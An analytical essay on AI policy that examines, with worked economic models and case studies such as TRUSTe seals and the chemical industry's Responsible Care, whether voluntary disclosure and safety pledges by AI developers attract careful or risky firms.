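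Ding uses this episode to introduce a model of a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must choose whether to publish a warning. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, but a rival can also infer something about the laboratory's progress and may speed up its own research. The warning contains no technical instructions or performance figures, so it reveals progress only because advanced laboratories are more likely to find such dangers.

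A confirmed danger makes rushing riskier for the rival, but catching up is worth more if the laboratory is ahead. The rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least a threshold, u.

The laboratory gains b from issuing a warning, which includes the benefit of better defences and any outside reward. It also pays a reporting cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses K_H and a less advanced one loses K_L, which is smaller because it has less of a lead to lose. When the rival speeds up after a share x of warnings, a laboratory warns only if its reporting cost is below b − Kx. The shares of dangers that the two kinds of laboratory report are therefore

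advanced: (b − K_H·x)/C
less advanced: (b − K_L·x)/C

Suppose K_L = 1, K_H = 3, b = 2, C = 6 and u = 0.5, and advanced laboratories make 60% of the dangerous findings (q = 0.6 in Ding's notation). If the rival never reacted, every laboratory would report a third of its findings. Advanced laboratories would then issue 60% of warnings, which is above the rival's 50% threshold, so the rival would react. If the rival always reacted, advanced laboratories would never warn, since they would lose 3 to gain 2. All warnings would then come from less advanced laboratories, so the rival would have no reason to speed up.

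The only stable outcome is in between. The rival must speed up just often enough that half of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves it indifferent:

0.6 × (2 − 3x) = 0.4 × (2 − x)

This gives x = 2/7, so the rival speeds up after about 29% of warnings. Ding's general formula, x = b/b†, gives the same answer, because b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) equals 7 here.

Advanced laboratories then report (2 − 6/7)/6, or 19%, of the dangers they find, and the others report (2 − 2/7)/6, or 29%. Given the same evidence, a laboratory with a reporting cost of 1.5 would warn if it were less advanced and stay silent if it were advanced. Every warning is true and the rival believes it, but there is still adverse selection, because advanced laboratories account for half of the published warnings and 63% of the dangers that go unreported.

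The result depends on how much a warning reveals. If q were below u, the rival wouldn't speed up after a warning, and both kinds of laboratory would report equally often.

### Subsidies, private channels and accidents

One remedy is to reward laboratories that warn, but this also makes the rival speed up more often. Suppose a subsidy raises b from 2 to 2.8. Advanced laboratories now report 27% of their findings and the others report 40%. The rival speeds up after 40% of warnings instead of 29%, and because there are also more warnings, it speeds up almost twice as often overall.

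Nobody would notice this from the warnings, because the rival adjusts its behaviour so that half of them still come from advanced laboratories. A regulator could see more warnings of the same quality and think the subsidy was a complete success.

A confidential channel works better in the model. Suppose laboratories can also report to defenders without the rival knowing, and that a confidential report is worth 1.7 to them, compared with 2 for a public warning, because it reaches fewer defenders. The rival now speeds up after only 10% of public warnings. Less advanced laboratories report 32% of their findings, all publicly. Advanced laboratories report 21% publicly and 7% confidentially, for a total of 28%. Both kinds report more than they did without the confidential channel, although the reward for a public warning hasn't changed.

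This works only if the rival can't see the confidential reports. A Frontier Model Forum (2026) issue brief describes information sharing through the Forum, an industry body whose members include competing developers. A channel that passes warnings between developers may be useful for other reasons, but it doesn't hide them from rivals.

Ding assumes that a warning lowers the probability of an accident by σ and that a rival's acceleration raises it by d, so a warning makes an accident less likely if dx is smaller than σ. This condition must hold whenever a laboratory warns without outside rewards. The laboratory pays for the report and risks losing its lead, and its only benefit is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, so it wouldn't warn if the warning made that accident more likely.

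Outside rewards such as a subsidy, good publicity or a safe harbour (protection from penalties for those who report) remove this guarantee, because a laboratory may then warn to get the reward. In Ding's own example, which uses somewhat different values, a warning cuts the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and a rival's acceleration adds 4, so warnings do harm overall once the rival accelerates in response to more than 75% of them.

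| Subsidy | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

The best subsidy here is 1.725. Larger subsidies are less effective and eventually do harm. If a laboratory already has enough to lose from an accident, the best subsidy is zero. At a subsidy of 3.25, adding a confidential channel makes the reduction in risk more than six times as large.

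### What Ding's model leaves out

Ding has no data on how often laboratories withhold warnings or how rivals respond to them. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded its programme for giving vetted cybersecurity users access to its models, but that programme had existed since February, and Ding accepts that one can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The closest evidence is OpenAI's report that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In that case a laboratory reacted quickly to news of a rival's progress, but the news was about mathematics and nobody had issued a safety warning.

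Real warnings also reveal more than those in Ding's model. Anthropic published benchmark results with its announcement, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the danger alone. And the model assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have more reason to warn than less advanced ones.

The reassuring result about accidents also depends on the assumption that the laboratory and its rival face the same accident. If a warning mainly protects the laboratory's own users while the rival's acceleration endangers everyone else, the laboratory might willingly issue warnings that increase total risk.

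Gan's model suggests that if every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow down to the pace they would choose together. In Ding's model, by contrast, a rule that forced laboratories to publish every dangerous finding would make the rival speed up every time, at least with the numbers used here. Gan's laboratories share the findings themselves, which removes the lead, whereas a warning in Ding's model only reveals that a lead probably exists.

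Anthropic's decision to warn the public is consistent with Ding's model, in which advanced laboratories still report some of their findings. Testing the model would require a record of the dangers that laboratories found but never published. Ding suggests requiring laboratories to keep confidential logs of their evaluations, which an oversight body or outside evaluator would hold, and comparing these logs with public warnings.

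### Not finding out

Ding's laboratory has already found the danger. A firm can also make sure that it never has anything to withhold. Ezell and Bucknall (2025), in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four ways in which AI developers might obstruct outsiders' understanding of risk:

- Information generation: influencing what research people do and how they do it.
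- Information visibility: controlling who sees the results, inside the company as well as outside.
- Perceived credibility: shaping how far people trust the evidence and how they interpret it.
- Acknowledgement: avoiding or limiting recognition that a risk exists.

The typology shows what developers could do, and doesn't measure how often they do it.

Controlling visibility is the most familiar of these. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that sometimes behaved erratically after its launch in February 2023. Many researchers wanted an explanation, but Microsoft never published a report. The public at least knew something had gone wrong.

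Influencing what research gets done is harder to detect, because nobody can leak a result that doesn't exist. A developer might never commission a worrying test, stop a study early, or choose a benchmark that its model will easily pass. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) discusses "incentivized ignorance" in companies that build algorithms and cites the Facebook Papers, internal documents that a whistleblower helped to release. They showed that Facebook had researched Instagram's emotional harm to younger users and concealed what it knew. Other companies could conclude that they should be more honest, or that they shouldn't do the research.

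The missing-evidence example shows who has most reason to avoid testing. A silent developer gets 1/3 whether or not it has run the test. A developer with no idea of its score has a one-in-three chance of a result below 1/3, which it can hide, and a two-in-three chance of a better one, which would average 2/3. Its expected value after testing is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9, so it should be willing to pay up to 2/9 for the test. A developer that already suspects a score below 1/3 expects to gain nothing. It also avoids creating a document that a court or a journalist might later find. (A duty to publish every result would make testing less attractive still.)

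Developers that skip a test may therefore be worse than average, contrary to the assumption in the simple model, as Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge in a footnote. If firms have some idea of their own risk, customers should treat a decision not to test as a bad sign. But they can do this only if they know which tests a careful developer would have run.

Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of policy response. Two of them, compulsory experiments and risk assessments by outsiders, would produce evidence that a developer preferred not to have. The list also includes protecting whistleblowers and limiting confidentiality, which can only reveal what somebody in the company already knows.

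## The view that the risky join for cover

If joining a scheme takes little money or effort and nobody checks what members do, a risky developer may gain more from membership than a safe one. The risky developer then joins to look safer than it is. Risky developers are the ones who take part, like the sellers of bad cars in Akerlof's used-car market.

### What a badge is worth

Suppose a scheme gives its members a badge, and joining costs $150,000 in fees and staff time. The badge adds only $100,000 to a careful developer's profits, because customers and officials already trust the company. It adds $300,000 to a careless developer's profits, because it spares the company awkward questions from journalists, customers and inspectors. The careless developer therefore joins and gains $150,000, while the careful one stays out because it would lose $50,000 by joining.

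Now suppose auditors catch half of the careless members and the scheme expels them. An expelled developer gets nothing from the badge and loses another $200,000 through bad publicity. Because the badge is now better evidence of care, its value rises by $100,000 for anyone who keeps it.

| Gain from joining ($ thousands) | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100 − 150 = −50 | 300 − 150 = +150 |
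| Audits and expulsion | 200 − 150 = +50 | ½ × 400 − ½ × 200 − 150 = −50 |

In general, a developer joins if (1 − q)V − qL > c, where q is its chance of expulsion, V the value of the badge, L the loss from being expelled and c the cost of joining. With the numbers in the second row, audits keep the careless developer out only if they catch more than 42% of careless members. Careful developers would also stay away if auditors wrongly expelled more than one in eight careful members.

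These checks make the membership list more reliable, but they leave careless developers outside the scheme, so officials learn nothing directly from them.

The example assumes that the badge is worth more to careless firms. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) give two reasons to expect this in the chemical industry. Dirty firms are more likely to face lawsuits, campaigns and inspections, so they benefit more from being able to say that they followed accepted practice. They also have more to learn from other members, which is an innocent reason to join. Some firms may also join to protect a good name. A company like Du Pont suffers whenever the public thinks badly of chemical makers, so it may want a programme even if other members do little.

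### Privacy seals

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from an organisation that vouched for how they treated visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked whether sites with seals were safer. He compared the membership lists of two seal programmes, TRUSTe and BBBOnline, with the company SiteAdvisor's safety ratings for about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's software gave a different email address to every web form it found and counted the junk mail that came back. It also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware.

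Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 were untrustworthy, or 5.4%. Among sites without one, the figure was 2.5%.

A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, about 17 per 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 per 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal. The result held after Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and also when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The journal version, Edelman's (2011) *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results*, reports the same pattern.

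TRUSTe charged members up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on their self-assessments. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require any change from a member.

One might expect visitors to stop believing in such a seal, after which no site would pay for it. Edelman suggests that some visitors never learn, and that others learn slowly, judging the seal by the sites that used to have it. TRUSTe's founders were reputable companies that wanted to avoid privacy regulation, and later members could benefit from the reputation they had built. The membership did get worse. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of members two years later and 3.4% in January 2006. (The last figure covers more members than the 5.4%, which is only for popular sites, so the size of the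 problem depends partly on which sites one counts.)

BBBOnline was stricter, since applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites (1%) were untrustworthy. At the rate for uncertified sites, about seven would be expected, but the difference could be due to chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnline is negative, though that could also be due to chance. The programme was also slow and small, with 631 certificates issued, and it later closed to new applicants.

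TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. The seal therefore had some requirements, but a programme that rejects 12% of applicants can still end up with bad members if enough bad sites apply. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe assessed sites on different things. TRUSTe's rules were mostly about privacy policies, and a member could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that visitors treat a seal as a sign of good business practice in general.

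Edelman's data don't show whether untrustworthy members were already untrustworthy when they joined or became careless once they had the seal. He did not observe how sites behaved in the past, and his historical figures assume that they never changed. A visitor can decide whether to trust a site without knowing which happened, but the organisation running the seal needs to know, because the first problem calls for better screening of applicants and the second for monitoring members after they join.

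### The chemical industry's code

Chemical companies started the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association required its members to take part in the programme.

The association's codes contained over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. They required an "ongoing reduction of wastes", which a firm could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

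King and Lenox could check the members' performance because US law already required factories to report their toxic emissions. They used reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, covering 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry. Adjusting for industry matters because, as Nash points out, trade associations have adopted such codes in industries that the public already regards as unsafe. Comparing members with firms in cleaner industries would make almost any code seem to attract polluters.

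In 1990, members of Responsible Care were dirtier than other firms of similar size in the same branches of the industry. They were also larger, better known and more likely to operate in dirty branches. This is weaker evidence of joining for cover than it seems, because firms took part by belonging to the trade association, and many had presumably joined it before the programme existed. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, since they knew what they were joining. They too were dirtier than firms that stayed out, although the difference was smaller. Firms that left were also dirtier than firms outside, so clean companies weren't leaving to get away from polluters.

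King and Lenox measured the effect of membership by how fast firms improved. Members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own past. That method removes any fixed difference between firms, such as old equipment, but its estimate of the effect of membership comes only from the few firms that joined or left during the period.

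They also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by about 2. This gap remained when they compared each firm with its own past. Membership might have relieved the pressure to improve. Or the programme may have put more pressure on firms outside it, in which case it helped to reduce pollution even though its members lagged behind.

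King and Lenox also caution that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, and may have improved in ways that the emissions data miss, such as preventing accidents. They add that the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The study gives fairly good evidence that Responsible Care attracted dirtier firms, much weaker evidence about why they joined, and no evidence that it made them improve faster.

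### Reductions on paper

A member can also use a scheme to publish flattering information. In 1994 the US Department of Energy began collecting voluntary reports of cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2007) describes rules that let a company report on its whole business or on a single project. The company could measure a reduction against any year from 1987 to 1990, the average of those years, or its own estimate of what would have happened without the project.

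A power company whose emissions rose from 100 to 110 million tons could report a reduction of 5 million, if it had a project that kept the total from reaching 115. The report might be accurate, but a reader who saw only the reduction would think the company's emissions had fallen.

Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reductions that electric utilities reported to a voluntary registry with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and non-participants' emissions fell. Participants tended to be large companies under strong regulatory pressure. Pressure from environmental groups made a company less likely to take part, which Kim and Lyon interpret as a sign that the groups saw the registry as greenwash, a way for companies to look greener than they are.

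This is both selective disclosure and joining for cover, though selective disclosure is easier to establish. Total emissions rise when a utility sells more electricity, so a growing company could look bad here without becoming more careless. An earlier version of the study used a two-stage model, which estimates how likely each company is to join and then accounts for that when estimating the effect of joining. Kim and Lyon found no significant effect of taking part on carbon intensity. The registry therefore seems to have given participants better publicity without changing how cleanly they operated.

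The Department of Energy tightened the rules in 2006 and added independent verification. It later proposed to repeal those requirements, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group, supported the repeal in *CEI comments on repealing DOE's 1605(b) Regulations*. The institute saw the stricter registry as a step towards a compulsory market in emissions permits.

### Early and late joiners

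Climate Challenge, another Department of Energy programme, ran from 1995 to 2000. Electric utilities set their own greenhouse gas targets and could leave without penalty. The industry hoped the programme would show that it didn't need regulation.

*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) studied 133 utilities. Of these, 61 joined a voluntary environmental agreement at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 51 never did. The early joiners had spent a larger share of their budgets on environmental protection than the utilities that never joined, and the late joiners had spent the smallest share. Early joiners were also more likely to belong to the industry's trade association and to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws.

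By the time the late joiners signed, staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after most participants agreed to join, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined. Such criticism makes a badge more valuable to companies that haven't earned it.

Early joiners cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than non-participants, by an estimated 7.5% of the starting level per year. Late joiners did not, and neither did participants as a whole.

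To separate selection from effect, Delmas and Montes-Sancho first predicted whether each utility would join early, join late or stay out. They then tested whether these predictions, rather than the utilities' actual choices, explained later changes in emissions. This works only if the factors behind the predictions affect emissions solely by making a utility more or less likely to join. Political pressure probably fails this condition, since it could lead a utility to cut emissions whether or not it joined. The estimate for early joiners also implies that an average utility would have cut its emissions rate by more than a third in five years. That is a large cut for a company whose power stations are built to last for decades, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. With only 21 late joiners, the study provides little evidence about them.

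Even so, Climate Challenge shows why a single conclusion about who joins a scheme can mislead. It first attracted utilities that had already made an effort, and later some that had made very little. The Paris Call was still open to endorsements after its launch, so its first signatories may be a poor guide to later ones.

Participants in Climate Challenge also accounted for over 70% of the industry's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, according to NRDC, an American environmental group, yet the industry's emissions were about 25% higher by 2000. Emissions might have risen even more without the programme. But when risky firms join for cover, a scheme can have very high risk-weighted coverage and still achieve little.

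### Programmes that attracted better firms

Not every voluntary programme attracts the worst firms. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency ran one called 33/50, which asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite two studies of the programme in which companies that had already made larger emissions cuts were more likely to join, mainly to publicise those cuts.

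33/50 may also have changed what companies did. Morgenstern and colleagues single out one of those two studies, a 1999 paper by Khanna and Damon that modelled participation and later releases together and found that participation reduced releases. Gamper-Rabindran later found that this result reversed in the chemical industry once she left out two chemicals that companies had to phase out by law anyway. Another study found that participants received fewer government inspections between 1993 and 1995. A company that expects fewer inspections has a reason to join whether or not it plans to cut its releases.

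In their own study, Morgenstern and colleagues examined manufacturers in two climate programmes, including the registry that Kim and Lyon studied. They used confidential census data to match each participating plant with a similar plant outside the programme, and also tried a model that allowed for unmeasured differences. Joining the registry was associated with a fall of 4% to 8% in electricity costs that lasted at least three years. Joining the other programme, Climate Wise, which offered technical advice, was associated with a rise of 3% to 5% that disappeared after two years. Neither programme clearly affected fuel costs. Matching can't account for anything the census didn't record, such as whether a manager would have saved energy anyway. Still, the registry may have had slightly more effect on manufacturers than on power companies.

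The best case for outside checks comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. A government regulator backed the institute. Twice the institute gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. But the industry had few companies and little competition, so the checks may not fully explain the institute's success.

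Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* summarises research on such programmes. It finds that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance, and that effective ones rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. This fits the badge example, although an industry that accepts outside checks may have been more serious about safety to begin with.

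### The charge of safetywashing

Some AI safety researchers and campaigners accuse AI companies of "safetywashing", a word they adapted from greenwashing. They claim companies sign pledges and publish safety documents to reassure the public and put off regulation, while developing their models much as they would have anyway. If so, outsiders can learn little about how careful a company is from its signature.

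The charge combines two claims, one about selection (careless companies are especially keen to join) and one about effect (joining doesn't change them). The second can be true without the first. King and Lenox could test both because every large chemical plant had to report its emissions. There is no comparable record of how dangerous each developer's models are, so nobody has shown that AI pledges attract the riskier companies.

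There is better evidence that some AI disclosures are too easy to make. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. All but two had a model card, and about three quarters of the cards had fields about safety. But these fields often contained only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no information on how the model was tested or when its safeguards failed.

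When almost every model has a model card, readers can't use the presence of one to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. The TRUSTe seal had a different problem, which was that untrustworthy sites were more likely to have it. A vague card doesn't prove bad faith, since the developer may have run no tests.

Defenders of voluntary pledges reply that even an insincere pledge gives critics a promise to hold the company to. Wang and colleagues, for instance, could score companies on their White House commitments because the companies had made them. A critic can ask a signatory why it hasn't done what it promised, which is easier than persuading a company that it should have made a promise.

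The case of Gratis Internet partly supports this. TRUSTe investigated the company in 2004 after users complained, and Edelman recounts that TRUSTe found nothing wrong. The New York Attorney General later sued the company and found that it had sold the personal details of 7.2 million people, contrary to its privacy policy. The policy hadn't prevented the sale, but investigators could compare the company's conduct with a written promise. They also had legal powers that ordinary critics lack.

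Responsible Care became stricter after researchers criticised it. By 2002 the industry had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business article, that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. But the researchers' criticism relied on emissions data that companies had to publish by law, and the codes were too vague for anyone to show that a member had broken them. Critics would find it much easier to check whether a company had kept a promise to run a named test before each release and publish the result than a promise to take safety seriously.

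The reply also depends on the assumption that an empty pledge does no harm in the meantime. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed privacy seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy, and named TRUSTe as an example. If officials put off a law because of a pledge, critics can quote the pledge but may lose an enforceable rule.

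## The view that voluntary schemes reach the firms that matter

On this fourth view, a voluntary scheme is worth having if it includes the few companies that build the most dangerous systems and starts years before a law would. People who hold this view can accept that many developers may stay silent and that some members may have joined to deflect scrutiny. Some economists add that firms look harder for dangers when they don't have to publish everything they find.

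### A few developers, most of the risk

Training the most capable models is so expensive that few companies attempt it. The White House launched its commitments in July 2023 with only seven signatories, and Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text explicitly targeted frontier models. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the agreements let officials evaluate models before release, and developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these versions lets officials see what a model can do without restrictions.

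When a few developers carry most of the risk, a voluntary scheme can cover most of it with few signatures, but a single refusal can leave a large gap. Suppose five of 50 developers carry 80% of the total risk in equal shares, and the other 45 split the rest equally. Signatures from the five would cover 80% of the risk. If one of them refused, the scheme would lose 16 percentage points of coverage, as much as if 36 of the smaller developers refused.

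Leading developers' disclosures can also provide information about companies that never sign. If a leading developer reports that its newest model finds serious software flaws, defenders can expect other developers' models to do the same before long, and can start patching. This inference works for capabilities but not for safeguards, or for a fault in one company's training that its competitors may not share.

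The argument is weakest for open-weight developers and late arrivals. An open-weight developer publishes the model itself, so anyone can run it and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. If such a developer hasn't signed, promises by the other leading companies don't restrain its users. Late arrivals reduce coverage more slowly. Suppose the five leaders in the example stay at 80 units of risk while the outsiders grow from 20 units to 80. Coverage falls from 80% to 50%, although no member has left.

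This matters less for harms that only the leading firms' models can cause for now, such as breaking into a well-defended network, because even a few months' warning of those harms is valuable. By contrast, an old model that anyone can download is good enough for making fake intimate images.

Sometimes the organisers choose who takes part. The US government has kept private its voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, and critics warned that officials might be deciding who gets a head start. In an invitation-only scheme, a company's absence reveals very little, because outsiders can't tell whether it refused or was never invited. They therefore can't penalise companies for staying out, and careful developers that weren't invited can't distinguish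 themselves by joining.

### Formats that later rules can copy

Defenders also see voluntary reporting as preparation for mandatory reporting. Kolt and colleagues describe what developers would report in enough detail that an agency could turn the description into a form. Developers would report plans for upcoming training runs, the results of safety tests, incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards, including cases where a procedure failed. Each kind of information has a matching document, such as a model card or a record of incidents with their causes and the company's response. They say that their categories broadly match those in the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and a British proposal, and that leading developers already reported some of this information.

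Governments need the practice too. An agency that receives such reports has to keep them secure, understand them, have the authority to act on them and stay impartial. Kolt and colleagues call this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to build. They also argue that regulators know much less about the technology than the industry does and have often been caught off guard. Early drafts of the AI Act, for example, didn't address general-purpose models at all. (Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, where two of the co-authors also worked, so the proposal probably reflects what a frontier developer could live with.)

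The largest trial of a common format is the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD, an intergovernmental policy forum, developed for the G7 countries in 2024. Organisations answer a standard set of questions about how they manage AI risks. The OECD's 2025 analysis of the answers, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, NTT and Fujitsu, as well as advisory, research and educational institutions. Many respondents were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risk, such as adversarial testing. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. Apart from some large firms, few respondents used watermarks or other tools to show where content came from.

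This is decent evidence that a common format is workable and that major developers will fill it in, but it is poor evidence about selection because the respondents volunteered and described their own conduct. The gap between large and small firms fits the concentration argument, but large firms also have more staff to write good answers.

A second format, the "if-then commitment", began inside the companies. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) works through the case of a model that could guide a novice in building a chemical or biological weapon. Sixteen companies had said they would produce frameworks of this general kind by the 2025 AI summit in Paris. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from that summit, Wildeford lists new or updated frameworks from DeepMind,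 Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. He considers pledges a better start than one might think, but says stronger measures will soon be necessary. The Carnegie Endowment considers the format useful under other kinds of enforcement too, so a regulator could adopt the same conditions and protections and add penalties.

Voluntary rules do sometimes become binding in this way. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) traces the cybersecurity framework that the US standards agency NIST published in 2014 as guidance for private companies. In 2016 officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around the framework's categories. A year later an executive order required agencies to use it and to report within 90 days how they were doing so. Agencies that did badly risked cuts to their computing budgets. Government contracts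 then spread the framework to suppliers, and several states gave companies that followed it a legal defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

Liu's counterexample is the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the Obama administration published in 2012 as a voluntary code and hoped to turn into law. Industry called the 2015 draft bill excessive, consumer groups said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress sponsored it. Liu argues that the outcomes differed because the government controls its own agencies and buys from contractors, but wasn't Facebook's customer. Liu expects the cybersecurity route to be available again for AI because the government buys a lot of it.

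However, that route would mostly bind developers that want government business. NIST's framework is still voluntary for private infrastructure companies in general, so the scheme might become stricter without reaching any more developers.

### Months instead of years

Pledges are quick to set up because nobody has to vote on them. The June 2026 executive order that created the US testing framework gave agencies until 1 August to design it, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). By contrast, a senator introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in 2024 and again in December 2025, and it had not reached a vote when Liu wrote about it in September 2026. The bill would require risk reviews before companies deploy AI in areas such as hiring and housing.

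That same month, six companies, including Google and Meta, signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment initially had no deadlines, but in December the signatories agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Still, four months from signature to internal standards is much faster than most legislation.

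Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the pledge. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but warns that the pledge leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Londoño was much harsher about the testing framework two months earlier, in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026). Evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. Under the secret framework, outsiders don't know which companies take part, what criteria the evaluators use or what they find. People may suspect officials of favouritism if they approve a model, or of a grudge if they block one. It is also unclear whether a developer would still be liable for a false safety claim after the government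 had cleared its model. Londoño accepts secrecy for details that would help an attacker, but not for things like the definition of a covered model. He would prefer Congress to write a framework that outlasts one administration.

These complaints carry more weight because they come from someone who favours light regulation. They also point to a drawback of speed. Officials could set up the framework in two months partly because they didn't have to explain it in public, but a scheme that publishes nothing is of little use as disclosure to anyone except the government.

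The best-known criticism of pledges is that they delay laws. WashU Law's *Professor Melissa J. Durkee on the “Click-and-Commit” World Order* summarises an essay about online platforms where states, companies and individuals make public promises that nobody can enforce. Durkee thinks these pledges enable rapid coordination but may weaken pressure for binding law and hide inaction. The Joint Commitment fits this worry, since Duball describes its signing as an indication that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

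But pledges haven't stopped legislation everywhere. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI after years of company pledges. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing in September 2026. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) says that members of the new US Congress want heavy regulation despite the Joint Commitment, though a bill would have to survive the president's veto. Nobody can observe how much sooner these laws would have come without the pledges. Pledges seem most likely to delay a law where officials already want to avoid one and can use a pledge as a respectable reason.

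There is also some doubt about how voluntary the American schemes are. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the testing framework amounts to licensing, because the administration decides when companies may release their most powerful models and who gets early access. If so, the government's power over releases may well bring in developers that would otherwise have stayed out, and voluntary schemes without that power would be unlikely to attract the same turnout.

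### Freedom to look for bad news

The economic argument against compulsory disclosure is that it can discourage firms from testing, and a firm can publish only what it knows. Suppose a safety test costs a developer 1, and good and bad results are equally likely. A good result earns 4 because customers like it, and the developer can hide a bad result at no cost. Testing then pays ½ × 4 − 1 = +1 on average, so the developer tests. If the law makes it publish bad results, and a published bad result loses it 4, testing pays ½ × 4 − ½ × 4 − 1 = −1. The developer then doesn't test, and neither it nor the public learns what the test would have shown.

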